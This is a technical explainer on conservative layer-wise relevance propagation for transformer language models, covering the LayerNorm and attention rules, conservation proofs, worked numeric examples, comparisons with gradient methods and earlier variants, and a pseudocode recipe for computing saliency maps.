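# Conservative layer-wise relevance propagation: computing it, checking it and testing whether it helps people

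## What relevance propagation does and what "conservative" means

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network. It starts from the number the network produced, say a score of 2 for "this review is positive", and works backwards one layer at a time, dividing that number among the neurons until every part of the input has a share, called its relevance. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers, and *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) applied it to text. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) introduced conservative LRP for transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, because the usual ways of dividing the score lose part of it inside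 a transformer.

### Saliency maps and what they leave out

Most people first see relevance scores in a saliency map, which marks the parts of an input by how much they mattered to the model's output, according to a particular method. For text, the map is usually the text itself with words coloured. Ali and colleagues print several maps for one sentence from a film review that a transformer classified as positive. Red marks words that pushed the score towards "positive", and blue marks words that pulled it down. Most of the methods they compared highlight "best" and "virtues".

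A map like this shows which parts of the input contributed to an output, how much, and in which direction. It covers only that input and that output, so a different sentence, or the score for "negative" instead, requires a new map.

Relevance propagation does not show how the model used the words, an objection that *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) repeats from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. If "not" and "bad" are both red, the model may have combined them as a negation, or it may have added them up as two unrelated clues.

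A map also doesn't show whether the output is right. In an example from Pafla and colleagues, the language model BERT had to find, in a short passage, the title that Genghis Khan received after his death. The correct answer, "Khagan", is in the passage, but BERT answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". The conservative LRP map for that answer marks, among other words, "posthumously declared". Those words are related to the wrong answer, so the map may accurately describe what BERT did without showing that the answer is wrong.

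Faithfulness and plausibility are two of the things people mean by a "good" map. Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how well it matches what people expect to see highlighted. A map can easily have one without the other. Ali and colleagues ran their method on a version of DistilBERT, a small public language model, that classifies film reviews. They found that names such as "lee", "barry" and "coen" pushed the score towards "positive", while "chan" and "castro" pushed it the other way. A reader who expects adjectives to determine the score will find it odd to see "barry" in red. But if the model did use the name, the map is faithful, and a more plausible map would have hidden the bias.

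The remaining sense is usefulness, which is whether a person with the map does some task, such as catching wrong answers, better than a person without it. Neither faithfulness nor plausibility guarantees usefulness. In the user study by Pafla and colleagues, participants who found the explanations more helpful tended to do worse at the task.

### The rule for a linear layer

A linear layer computes each neuron's value as a weighted sum. Write $a_i$ for the activation of input neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ for the weight on its connection to neuron $j$, and $b_j$ for a constant that the network adds, the bias:

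$$z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j$$

Suppose neuron $j$ already has a relevance $R_j$. The basic rule of Bach and colleagues divides it among the inputs in proportion to what each of them put into the sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

The fraction is input $i$'s share of $z_j$, and the sum over $j$ adds up the relevance $i$ receives from all the neurons it feeds. An input receives relevance only if its weight and activation are both nonzero. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) defends this with the intuition that a feature should count as relevant if it is present and the classifier reacts to it. Most networks then apply an activation function to $z_j$, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. LRP passes relevance through this step unchanged.

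A small network with two inputs shows the whole procedure. Let $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, with no biases for now:

$$h_1 = 2x_1 - x_2 = 3, \qquad h_2 = x_1 + 2x_2 = 4, \qquad f = 2h_1 - h_2 = 2$$

Both hidden values are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them. The output's starting relevance is its value, 2. That value is the sum of 6 from $h_1$ and −4 from $h_2$, so the rule gives them relevances of $\frac{6}{2}\cdot 2 = 6$ and $\frac{-4}{2}\cdot 2 = -4$.

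Now the hidden layer. Into $h_1 = 3$, the first input put 4 and the second put −1, so the 6 units at $h_1$ split into $\frac{4}{3}\cdot 6 = 8$ for $x_1$ and $\frac{-1}{3}\cdot 6 = -2$ for $x_2$. Into $h_2 = 4$, each input put 2, so each takes half of the −4. Adding up:

$$R_1 = 8 - 2 = 6, \qquad R_2 = -2 - 2 = -4$$

The first input has positive relevance and the second negative relevance, and they sum to 2, which is the output. One input's relevance can therefore be larger than the whole output. Relevances are signed amounts of the score, so reading them as percentages is misleading.

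The rule is numerically unstable when large contributions nearly cancel, because the denominator is then close to zero and the shares become very large. For example, contributions of 5 and −4.99 give fractions of 500 and −499. The standard fix is a stabiliser, a small number $\varepsilon$ that moves the denominator $z_j$ away from zero. The stabiliser absorbs a little relevance.

### Two gradient methods

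LRP has two common competitors that work with gradients. The gradient of the output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input moves a little. Gradient × Input multiplies the two:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

In the small network the gradients are 3 and −4, so Gradient × Input gives 6 and −4, the same as LRP. The basic LRP rule and Gradient × Input give the same result in any network of linear layers and ReLU, but they differ in networks with other kinds of layer.

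A gradient describes the effect of small changes in the input, which is not quite what a reader of a relevance map wants to know. Arras and colleagues (2017) illustrate the difference with a picture of a car. Sensitivity analysis, which scores inputs by their squared gradients, shows what would make the picture more or less a car, while LRP addresses the question "what makes this image a car at all?" Multiplying the gradient by the input helps but does not remove the problem. For example, the function $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ rises with $x$ up to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 3$ the output is 1 and only $x$ can be responsible, yet the gradient is zero and so is Gradient × Input.

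Integrated Gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For the flat function with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first third of the path and 0 afterwards. The average is $\frac13$, and $3 \cdot \frac13 = 1$, which recovers the output. This method requires computing gradients at many points along the path and choosing a baseline, which for text is usually a vector of zeros. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) object in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that someone explaining a real model has no correct map to compare against, and so no criterion for tuning such choices. LRP needs no baseline and only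 one forward and one backward pass.

### Conservation

An attribution method has the property of conservation if the relevances of the inputs add up to the output score:

$$\sum_i R_i = f(x)$$

Other papers call the same property completeness or efficiency. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) justifies completeness on the grounds that it gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. If relevance is conserved, a score of 6 represents six units of output; otherwise we know only that it is higher than a score of 3. Integrated Gradients satisfies a version of this property in which the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline input, so they account for the full output only when $f(x') = 0$.

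LRP sets a stricter standard, because the sum has to hold at every layer and not only at the input. With $R_i^{(l)}$ for the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, and $L$ for the last layer:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(0)} = \sum_i R_i^{(1)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(L)} = f(x)$$

In the example, the relevance sums to 2 at the output and to 6 − 4 = 2 at both the hidden layer and the input. Layer-wise conservation is useful because, if the total at the input is wrong, one can check each layer to find where relevance was lost. Ali and colleagues used it this way on transformers. Integrated Gradients as normally applied does not allow this check, but *LIG* (2026) applies it between neighbouring layers, where completeness plays the role that conservation plays in LRP.

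In conservative LRP, "conservative" means that the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Bach and colleagues compare the layer-wise equation to a conservation law. The word doesn't mean that a map is cautious or highlights fewer words. Ordinary LRP has aimed at conservation from the start. In 2022, Ali and colleagues added a way to keep the sum intact, or nearly so, through the parts of a transformer that would otherwise change it.

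The word "nearly" is needed because of biases. If $h_1$ in the example has a bias of 1, then $h_1 = 4$ and $f = 4$. The hidden neurons now receive 8 and −4. The inputs still receive 6 and −4, which sum to 2, and the other 2 units go to the bias. One can spread this remainder over the inputs or count the bias as an extra neuron. Otherwise, the sum over the inputs doesn't equal the output. Arras and colleagues (2025) state that the sum is exact only with all biases set to zero. Ali and colleagues report "mild breaks" in their own results and suspect the same cause.

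Conservation alone doesn't prove much about a map. Bach and colleagues warned in the original paper that a decomposition with the right sum is neither unique nor necessarily meaningful, and they gave a counterexample that also applies to the small network. Dividing the output of 2 in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions, 6 and 4, gives the inputs 1.2 and 0.8. These scores add up to 2, but the second input, which pulled the score down, now appears to support it. Even arbitrary scores can be rescaled until they add up, and the 2025 paper by Arras and colleagues criticises some earlier transformer versions of LRP for enforcing the sum with a normalisation step of this kind.

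*HiLRP* (2026), a method for image transformers, presents the conservation equation as what separates a relevance map from a mere "saliency heuristic". That is fair as a definition, but it would be a mistake to treat conservation as a sign of quality. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) gives a better formulation, which is that many decompositions conserve relevance, but a faithful one must also approximate the function that the network computes.

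This method goes by several names. Ali and colleagues, in 2022, called the approach "conservative propagation" and the full method LRP (AH+LN), after its rules for attention heads and LayerNorm. Pafla and colleagues write "conservative LRP", shortened to con-LRP. Later papers also use CP-LRP, which *HiLRP* expands as a "conservation-preserving attention rule". *HiLRP* lists the treatment of normalisation as a separate component, so its label may cover only the attention half of the 2022 method. The 2025 comparison by Arras and colleagues calls the 2022 method simply "LRP", to distinguish it from the newer AttnLRP. When a table of transformer results lists only "LRP", readers should check whether that version treats the attention weights as constants, because if it doesn't, it is a different method.

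### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called the token embedding. At the input, relevance propagation therefore assigns a relevance value to each number in these vectors. A token's score is the sum of the relevance values in its vector.

The tokens then exchange information through attention. From each token's vector the model computes a query, a key and a value, which are again vectors. It matches the query at position $j$ with the key at every position $i$ to get a matching score $q_{ij}$, and a function called softmax turns these scores into positive attention weights $p_{ij}$ that add up to 1. The result at position $j$ is the weighted sum of the values $v_i$:

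$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_{ij})}{\sum_{i'}\exp(q_{i'j})}, \qquad y_j = \sum_i p_{ij} v_i$$

Between such steps a transformer uses LayerNorm, which keeps the numbers in a steady range by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. At the end, a linear layer produces the logits, one score for each possible class or next token before the scores are converted to probabilities. LRP divides up the logit of interest, $f(x)$.

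The attention sum has the form of a linear layer with $p_{ij}$ as the weights. The rule for linear layers would apply if these weights were fixed, but the model computes them from the same tokens whose relevance is being measured. It also computes the standard deviation in LayerNorm from those tokens. A token can therefore affect the result through its value, through the attention weights, or through the scaling in LayerNorm, and the fraction $a_i w_{ij} / z_j$ accounts only for the first. Ali and colleagues therefore treat both the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants when they compute the explanation.

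## Where relevance is lost in a transformer, and the two rules that keep it

Ali and colleagues found where relevance is lost by treating Gradient × Input as a form of LRP. Gradient × Input is normally calculated only at the network's input, but the same product exists at every layer, and a simple formula connects the products at neighbouring layers. That formula works like an LRP rule, so one can check which parts of a transformer change the total relevance. Linear layers keep the total, apart from what goes to their biases. LayerNorm removes nearly all of it, and attention heads can increase or decrease it.

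### Gradient × Input as a relevance rule

Let $x_i$ be the inputs of some layer, $y_j$ its outputs and $f$ the output of the whole network. Gradient × Input assigns these relevances:

$$R(x_i) = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}, \qquad R(y_j) = y_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

The chain rule of calculus expresses the gradient at the inputs through the gradient at the outputs:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

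Now multiply both sides by $x_i$ and write $\partial f/\partial y_j$ as $R(y_j)/y_j$:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,\partial y_j/\partial x_i}{y_j}\,R(y_j)$$

Here 0/0 counts as 0. In a linear layer the derivative $\partial y_j/\partial x_i$ is just the weight $w_{ij}$, and the formula turns into the basic LRP rule. That is why the two methods agreed on the small network in the previous section. In other layers the formula still hands relevance down, but nothing guarantees that the shares add up to one. Adding over the inputs shows when they do:

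$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{\sum_i x_i\,\partial y_j/\partial x_i}{y_j}\,R(y_j)$$

The numerator is the rate at which $y_j$ grows when all the inputs grow in proportion. If making every input 1% larger makes $y_j$ 1% larger, the numerator equals $y_j$, the fraction is 1, and the layer conserves relevance. Functions with this property are called homogeneous of degree one. They include ReLU and linear layers without a bias, but not LayerNorm or attention.

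### LayerNorm removes nearly all of the relevance

For a group of $N$ numbers with mean $\mathrm{E}[x]$ and variance $\mathrm{Var}[x]$, the core of LayerNorm is:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}}$$

The $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It belongs to the model and has nothing to do with the LRP stabiliser of the same name. If every input grows by 1%, the numerator grows by 1% and so does the standard deviation, so the output hardly changes. The total of Gradient × Input below the layer must therefore be close to zero, whatever it was above. Ali and colleagues prove the exact relation:

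$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, the layer passes on about one hundred-thousandth of the relevance. It would pass on half only if $\varepsilon$ equaled the variance.

The proof splits LayerNorm into two operations. Subtracting the mean is linear, so it conserves relevance, and only the division remains. Write $\tilde x_i = x_i - \mathrm{E}[x]$ for the centred values and $s = \sqrt{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}$ for the divisor. Each centred value appears in its own numerator and also in the shared divisor, so the derivative has two terms:

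$$\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial \tilde x_i} = \frac{\delta_{ij}}{s} - \frac{\tilde x_i\,\tilde x_j}{N s^3}$$

The symbol $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The term with the minus sign is the effect through the divisor. Multiplying by $\tilde x_i$ and adding over $i$ gives the numerator of the conservation test:

$$\sum_i \tilde x_i\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial \tilde x_i} = \frac{\tilde x_j}{s} - \frac{\tilde x_j}{s}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{s^2} = y_j\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)$$

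Every output loses the same fraction, which gives the equation above. The loss comes entirely from the effect through the divisor, and this suggests the repair. The LN-rule treats the factor $1/s$ as a constant while it computes the explanation. What is left of LayerNorm is then a linear operation, and the basic LRP rule applies to it:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - \frac1N)}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,(\delta_{i'j} - \frac1N)}\,R(y_j)$$

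The constant $1/s$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The rule does not treat the mean as a constant, so each input still receives relevance for its part in the mean that LayerNorm subtracts. The $\frac1N$ comes from that part.

An example with three numbers shows the difference. If $x = (5, 3, 1)$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.63, so the outputs are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Let the network's output $f$ be the first of these.

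| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 5 | 3 | 1 | |
| Gradient × Input | 0.51 | −0.61 | 0.10 | 0 |
| LN-rule | 2.04 | −0.61 | −0.20 | 1.22 |

(A channel is one of the numbers in a token's vector. Because of rounding, a row can miss its total by 0.01.)

For the LN-rule, the three inputs contribute $5\cdot\frac23 = 3.33$, $3\cdot(-\frac13) = -1$ and $1\cdot(-\frac13) = -0.33$ to the centred value of 2. Dividing each by 2 and multiplying by 1.22 gives the bottom row.

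Here, Gradient × Input returns nonzero scores that look ordinary but cancel out, so the problem is hard to notice from the map alone. By absolute size, Gradient × Input ranks channel 2 first, while the LN-rule ranks channel 1 first and gives it more than three times the relevance of any other channel.

Channel 3 changes sign between the two methods, which shows what the LN-rule leaves out. If we raise the third input from 1 to 1.1, the mean rises, which lowers the first output. But the three inputs also move closer together, so the standard deviation falls, which raises the output. The second effect is stronger, and the output goes up from 1.22 to about 1.24. Gradient × Input's positive score for the third input matches this increase. The LN-rule assigns −0.20 because it holds the divisor fixed and counts only the third input's contribution to the mean. It accounts for how the value 1.22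 came about under that assumption, but it can give the wrong sign for somebody who wants to know what a small change would do.

#### What N stands for

Ali and colleagues define $N$ in the LN-rule as the number of tokens in the input sequence, and they describe the mean and variance as running over the activations of one channel. BERT's LayerNorm instead normalises over the channels of a single token, of which the base version has 768. The proof holds either way, because $N$ is the number of values that share a mean and a standard deviation. But code that implements the formula explicitly for BERT has to use the number of channels. With the number of tokens, it would pass relevance between words that LayerNorm never mixes.

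With the correct $N$, the LN-rule leaves each token's total relevance unchanged and only moves relevance between that token's channels. (LayerNorm's learned bias, if included, also receives some of the relevance.) A saliency map for text shows only the total for each token, so LayerNorm by itself doesn't change the map. Gradient × Input instead shrinks each token's total to almost nothing at every LayerNorm.

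How much relevance the whole network loses depends on where its LayerNorms are. Transformers have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, so relevance can travel around the block. In the design that Arras and colleagues call Pre-LayerNorm, the LayerNorm is inside the block, so the skip connection bypasses it. In Post-LayerNorm models, such as BERT, the LayerNorm comes after the addition, so all the relevance has to pass through it.

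### Attention adds a covariance term

Ali and colleagues write the weighted sum of an attention head with the tokens $x_i$ in place of the values, because the matrix that produces the values is a linear layer and one can deal with it separately:

$$y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\,x_i, \qquad q_{ij} = \frac{(W_K^\top x_i)^\top (W_Q^\top x'_j)}{\sqrt{d_K}}$$

Softmax turns the matching scores $q_{ij}$ into the attention weights $p_{ij}$. The learned matrices $W_K$ and $W_Q$ produce the keys and queries, $d_K$ is the length of a key, and $x'_j$ is the token that supplies the query. In self-attention, the same tokens supply the queries, keys and values, so a token's relevance is the sum of what it receives as a source of queries and as a source of keys and values.

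Apply the 1% test again. If all tokens grow by 1%, the vectors in the weighted sum grow by 1%, and with fixed weights the output would too. But each matching score grows by about 2%, since it is a product of a key and a query. Larger scores make the softmax more lopsided, so the tokens that were already ahead get still more weight. The output therefore changes by 1% plus whatever this shift in the weights contributes. The result of Ali and colleagues makes that precise:

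$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j}, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

Here $q_{:j}$ means all the scores for position $j$, and $\mathrm{Cov}_j$ is the covariance between these scores and the token vectors, with the attention weights at $j$ as the probabilities. It is large when the tokens that match the query well have systematically different vectors from those that match badly. This is usually true to some degree, because the scores are computed from the same vectors. The term can have either sign, so a head can end up with too much or too little relevance.

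The proof follows a token's two routes into the output. A token $x_i$ acts through the weighted sum and, as a key, through the weights. With $\mathrm{E}_j[x]$ for the weighted average of the tokens, which is $y_j$ itself, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j p_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j} + \sum_j p_{ij}\,\frac{\partial q_{ij}}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - \mathrm{E}_j[x])^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

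When we multiply by $x_i$ and add over all tokens, the left-hand sum becomes $\sum_j R(y_j)$, which is the incoming relevance. In the other sum, $x_i^\top\,\partial q_{ij}/\partial x_i$ equals $q_{ij}$ because the score is linear in $x_i$. This leaves the average of $q_{ij}(x_i - \mathrm{E}_j[x])$ under the attention weights, which is a covariance. The query token acts only through the scores, and the same calculation for it gives the covariance again, hence the factor of 2.

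Ali and colleagues state the result for centred inputs, meaning that the scores and the token vectors both average to zero under the attention weights. This assumption simplifies their equation but isn't needed. In the general version in their appendix, both extra terms are already covariances, because subtracting the mean from one of two variables is enough to get a covariance.

Suppose there are two tokens, each a single number, with $x = (2, 1)$. The query is 1 and the scores equal the tokens, so $q = (2, 1)$. Softmax gives attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is $0.73\cdot 2 + 0.27\cdot 1 = 1.73$.

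| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 1.86 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 2.12 |
| AH-rule | 1.46 | 0.27 | 0 | 1.73 |

Gradient × Input distributes 2.12 units of relevance for an output of 1.73. This total matches the equation, since the covariance between scores and tokens is 0.197 and $1.73 + 2\cdot 0.197 = 2.12$. The equation holds here even though nothing in this example is centred.

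The excess is also distributed unevenly. Token 2 receives only 0.07, though it contributed 0.27 to the sum. Making it slightly larger would increase its contribution to the output but also shift attention away from token 1, which has the larger value. These two effects nearly cancel in the gradient.

For the AH-rule, Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights $p_{ij}$ as constants. The head is then a linear layer with those weights, and relevance follows the basic rule:

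$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,p_{i'j}}\,R(y_j)$$

In the example, the shares are the two products in the weighted sum, 1.46 and 0.27. A token gets relevance for what it contributed given the attention it received, regardless of why it received that attention. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), which calls this rule CP-LRP, notes that no relevance passes through the attention weights, so none is sent back through the softmax. Queries and keys therefore get zero relevance, which is the main objection to conservative LRP and the starting point of AttnLRP.

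Arras and colleagues trace this idea to a rule for recurrent networks, an earlier type of model that reads text one word at a time. These networks also multiply a "signal", which carries the content, by a "gate", a number that controls how much of the signal gets through. The rule gives all the relevance to the signal. In a transformer, the attention weight is the gate and the value is the signal.

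### What the rules assume, and what still leaks

Both rules replace part of the model with a linear version whose attention weights and divisors are fixed. This version gives the same output as the model on the input in question, but would respond differently to other inputs. LRP makes this simplification to divide up the output itself. Plain gradients don't need it, as Arras and colleagues point out, but they don't divide up the output. ALTI-Logit, a 2023 method that breaks the output score into contributions layer by layer, also fixes the attention weights and the standard deviation.

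Both rules can be implemented without coding their formulas, by detaching the attention weights and the LayerNorm divisor and then running Gradient × Input. Arras and colleagues prove that this gives the same relevances. It also makes it easy to use one rule without the other, as Ali and colleagues did in their faithfulness tests. On all nine of their datasets, the LN-rule alone improved on Gradient × Input by more than the AH-rule alone did. This fits the algebra, since LayerNorm removes almost all relevance while attention only adds a correction.

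They also checked conservation directly, with one transformer trained on film reviews and another on images of handwritten digits. For each input, they plotted the model's output score against the sum of the relevance scores. The two numbers nearly matched with both rules, but not with Gradient × Input. On the digits, Gradient × Input gave sums that were almost anticorrelated with the output scores, tending to fall as the output scores rose. Its relevance scores are therefore hard to read as shares of the output.

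Activation functions may also contribute to the remaining mismatch, since biases are probably not its only cause. After each attention block, a transformer has a block of fully connected layers, often with the activation function GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. GELU fails the 1% test. Gradient × Input multiplies relevance by 1.29 at an input of 1 and by −0.53 at an input of −1, which flips its sign. Arras and colleagues report that the 2022 implementation had LRP rules only inside the attention blocks, not for this step. Their version passes relevance through the activation function unchanged, as ordinary LRP does. They credit a 2023 paper by Eberle and colleagues with the first LRP implementation for a complete transformer.

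Some relevance can still be lost. The later paper *HiLRP* reports that its version of the attention rule retains 0.82 of the relevance on image transformers. That figure does not carry over to BERT, because it comes from a different kind of model and different companion rules. But "conservative" should be read as a property of the two rules, and anyone who applies them to a new model needs to measure the total relevance.

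### How earlier versions of LRP handled transformers

The two results above are about Gradient × Input, so they do not prove that every version of LRP for transformers before 2022 lost relevance in the same way. Several of those versions had their own rules, and most of them keep the total relevance by other means, at least within single steps.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) propagated relevance from the output of a translation model back to its attention heads to find which heads matter. They didn't propagate it further, so their method ranks heads but doesn't show which words matter. Their rules cover weighted sums and products. The product rule gives each factor a share of the relevance in proportion to its value, and it conserves relevance because the shares add up to one. But if the factors are 0.5 and 4, the larger one gets eight times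 as much relevance, which is odd because a product depends on both equally. Voita and colleagues ignore activation functions and give no rules for softmax or LayerNorm.

Those rules came a year later. In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) studied how much each translated word depends on the original sentence and how much on the translation so far. For softmax, LayerNorm and skip connections, they used a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value at one point plus its slope times the distance from that point. With zero as the point, the slope terms are the same products as in Gradient × Input. They kept only the positive terms and divided the relevance in proportion to them, so the total relevance stays the same.

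In the LayerNorm example, the slope terms are 0.51, −0.61 and 0.10, and the value at zero is 0 for any $\varepsilon$ above zero. Discarding the negative term and sharing out 1.22 in proportion to the other two gives relevances of 1.02, 0 and 0.20. These add up to the output, as the LN-rule's scores do, but channel 2 receives no relevance and channel 3 receives positive relevance, where the LN-rule gives it −0.20. So the equation of Ali and colleagues does not apply to this version, but the shares still come from the gradients whose sum LayerNorm reduced to zero.

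Keeping only positive terms suited the question, because the result can be read as the percentage of a prediction that came from the source sentence. The reason they give, though, is that the patterns did not look reasonable in maps that also used negative terms. That is a judgement of plausibility, and it gives little evidence about faithfulness.

Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, took a similar approach to sentiment classification, using a Taylor expansion at zero for the attention layers and skip connections. They scored each word by summing the absolute values of the relevances in its vector. This removes the sign, so a word that counted against the predicted class looks the same as one that supported it. The word scores also no longer sum to the output, even if the relevances did.

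The version closest to the 2022 analysis is in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), where Chefer, Gur and Wolf proved that the gradient-based rule conserves relevance when a layer adds two inputs but does not always conserve it when the layer multiplies two matrices, as attention does with its weights and values. For example, let $u = 2$, $v = 3$ and $y = uv = 6$, and give $y$ a relevance of 6. The rule assigns 6 to $u$ and another 6 to $v$, so the total doubles.

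After each such step, they scaled down the relevances of the two inputs so that the total equals the relevance that came in, which here leaves 3 for each. They applied the same normalisation to skip connections, where the sum is already right but the individual scores can become very large. If a layer adds 1000 and −999, a relevance of 1 splits into 1000 and −999. The normalisation turns these into two shares of about 0.5. This is more stable, but the −999 now has positive relevance even though it lowered the sum. Splitting by absolute size, which Bach and colleagues warned about, has the same defect.

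The final map of Chefer and colleagues also differs from the relevance that arrives at the input. To build it, they take the relevance at each layer's attention weights, multiply it by the gradient, keep the positive part and average over the heads. They then add an identity matrix to represent the skip connection and multiply the resulting matrices across layers. For a classifier, the map is the row for the special classification token. Its scores are all zero or positive, and they need not add up to the output score.

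The 2022 experiments did not compare conservative LRP with these earlier versions of LRP, so we don't know from them whether its maps are more faithful. Ali and colleagues compared their method with Gradient × Input, three methods based on attention weights, and a later method by Chefer's team that combines attention with gradients.

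## Computing a conservative LRP map step by step

To compute a conservative LRP map, one edits the model's code and then runs Gradient × Input on it. The edits leave the model's output unchanged and alter only its gradients. This makes the method short to write but easy to get wrong, because a model with a missing edit still predicts normally and still produces a map. The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

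```
Edits to the model
  attention head:  y = detach(softmax(q)) · v
  LayerNorm:       y = γ · (x − mean(x)) / detach(sqrt(var(x) + ε)) + β
  activation g:    y = x · detach(g(x) / x)          (0 where x = 0)

One map
  e = embeddings of the tokens
  f = the score to explain, from a forward pass on e
  G = gradient of f with respect to e, from one backward pass
  R[token] = sum over dimensions of e[token] · G[token]
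  R[word]  = sum of R[token] over the pieces of the word
  compare the sum of R over all tokens with f
```

`detach` is a function in PyTorch, the library in which most of these models run. γ and β are LayerNorm's learned scale and bias. The first two edits are the AH-rule and the LN-rule as Ali and colleagues recommend them. The activation edit comes from later work and fixes a leak in their 2022 procedure.

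Dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training, has to be off. Otherwise every run explains a slightly different network.

### The score to explain

The map explains whatever number the backward pass starts from. For a classifier, this should be a logit or a difference of logits, not a probability. If a two-class model assigns 99% probability to one class, its logits differ by 4.6, but at that point the probability rises at a rate of only 0.0099 per unit of difference. Even with every edit in place and no biases, a map of the probability would add up to about 0.05 (4.6 × 0.0099) instead of 0.99.

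Starting from the training loss is a worse mistake. The loss falls when the logit of the true label rises, so words that supported the true label tend to get negative relevance.

The next choice is whether to explain the predicted label or the true one, which differ only when the model is wrong. The predicted label suits someone who wants to know why the model gave its answer, and it is the only option in normal use, where nobody knows the true label yet. A map for the true label shows which words supported the correct answer that the model did not give.

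LXT's *Quickstart*, the tutorial for a software library from the team behind AttnLRP, includes an example of a wrong prediction. A BERT model that judges whether sentences are grammatical labels one containing "they has lots of parameters" as "acceptable". In the map for that label, "has" gets negative relevance, which the tutorial takes to mean that the model registered the mistake but not strongly enough. That may be right, but a map of one logit can't confirm it, because the label depends on both logits and "has" might have lowered the score for "unacceptable" too.

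Mapping the difference between two logits removes relevance that a word contributes equally to both. If "film" adds 0.5 to the logit for "positive" and 0.5 to the logit for "negative", it has relevance 0.5 in each logit's map but zero in the map of the difference, because it did nothing to decide between them. Since the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, one can either subtract one map from the other or run a single backward pass from the difference. Either way, the total to check against is the difference between the logits.

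Ali and colleagues explained the difference between the "positive" and "negative" outputs when they looked for names that bias DistilBERT. Arras and colleagues studied language models that had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and explained the logit of the predicted form minus the logit of the other form. This subtraction removes whatever made the verb likely in either form and leaves what made the model choose singular or plural.

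Another reason to prefer a difference for a model that predicts the next word is that the level of a single logit is partly arbitrary. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. According to LXT, GPT-2 produces mostly negative logits, and with short prompts this can flip the signs of the map. The tutorial's remedy is to give the chosen word's logit a weight of 1 and every other logit a weight of −1/N, where N is the vocabulary size. The result is almost the chosen logit minus the average logit. The tutorial calls this equivalent to explaining the softmax output, which is too strong, because softmax weights the competing words by their probabilities, not equally. It also says that no official benchmark has tested the remedy yet.

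An answer of several tokens has a score for each token. One can add the scores before the backward pass or make a separate map for each. The same choice applies to a question-answering model that uses separate logits to mark the first and last tokens of its answer.

### Which embeddings count as the input

BERT adds three vectors for each token before its first layer: one for the word piece, one for its position and one for its segment, which distinguishes a question from the passage that follows. Ali and colleagues measured conservation on embeddings that included the position vectors. LXT's example code for BERT multiplies the gradient by the word-piece vectors alone.

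The two choices give different maps. The basic LRP rule divides relevance at an addition in proportion to the terms. If a channel gets 0.6 from the word and 0.2 from the position, a quarter of its relevance goes to the position, and a map of the word vectors leaves that quarter out. The proportion varies across channels and tokens, so the ranking of the words can also change.

The combined vector is the better input for checking the total, because it leaves nothing out. The word vector alone suits someone who wants to separate a word's contribution from that of its position, as long as they report the remaining relevance. BERT also applies a LayerNorm to the combined vector. Each token's total relevance is the same before and after this step, apart from the share that belongs to the LayerNorm's bias.

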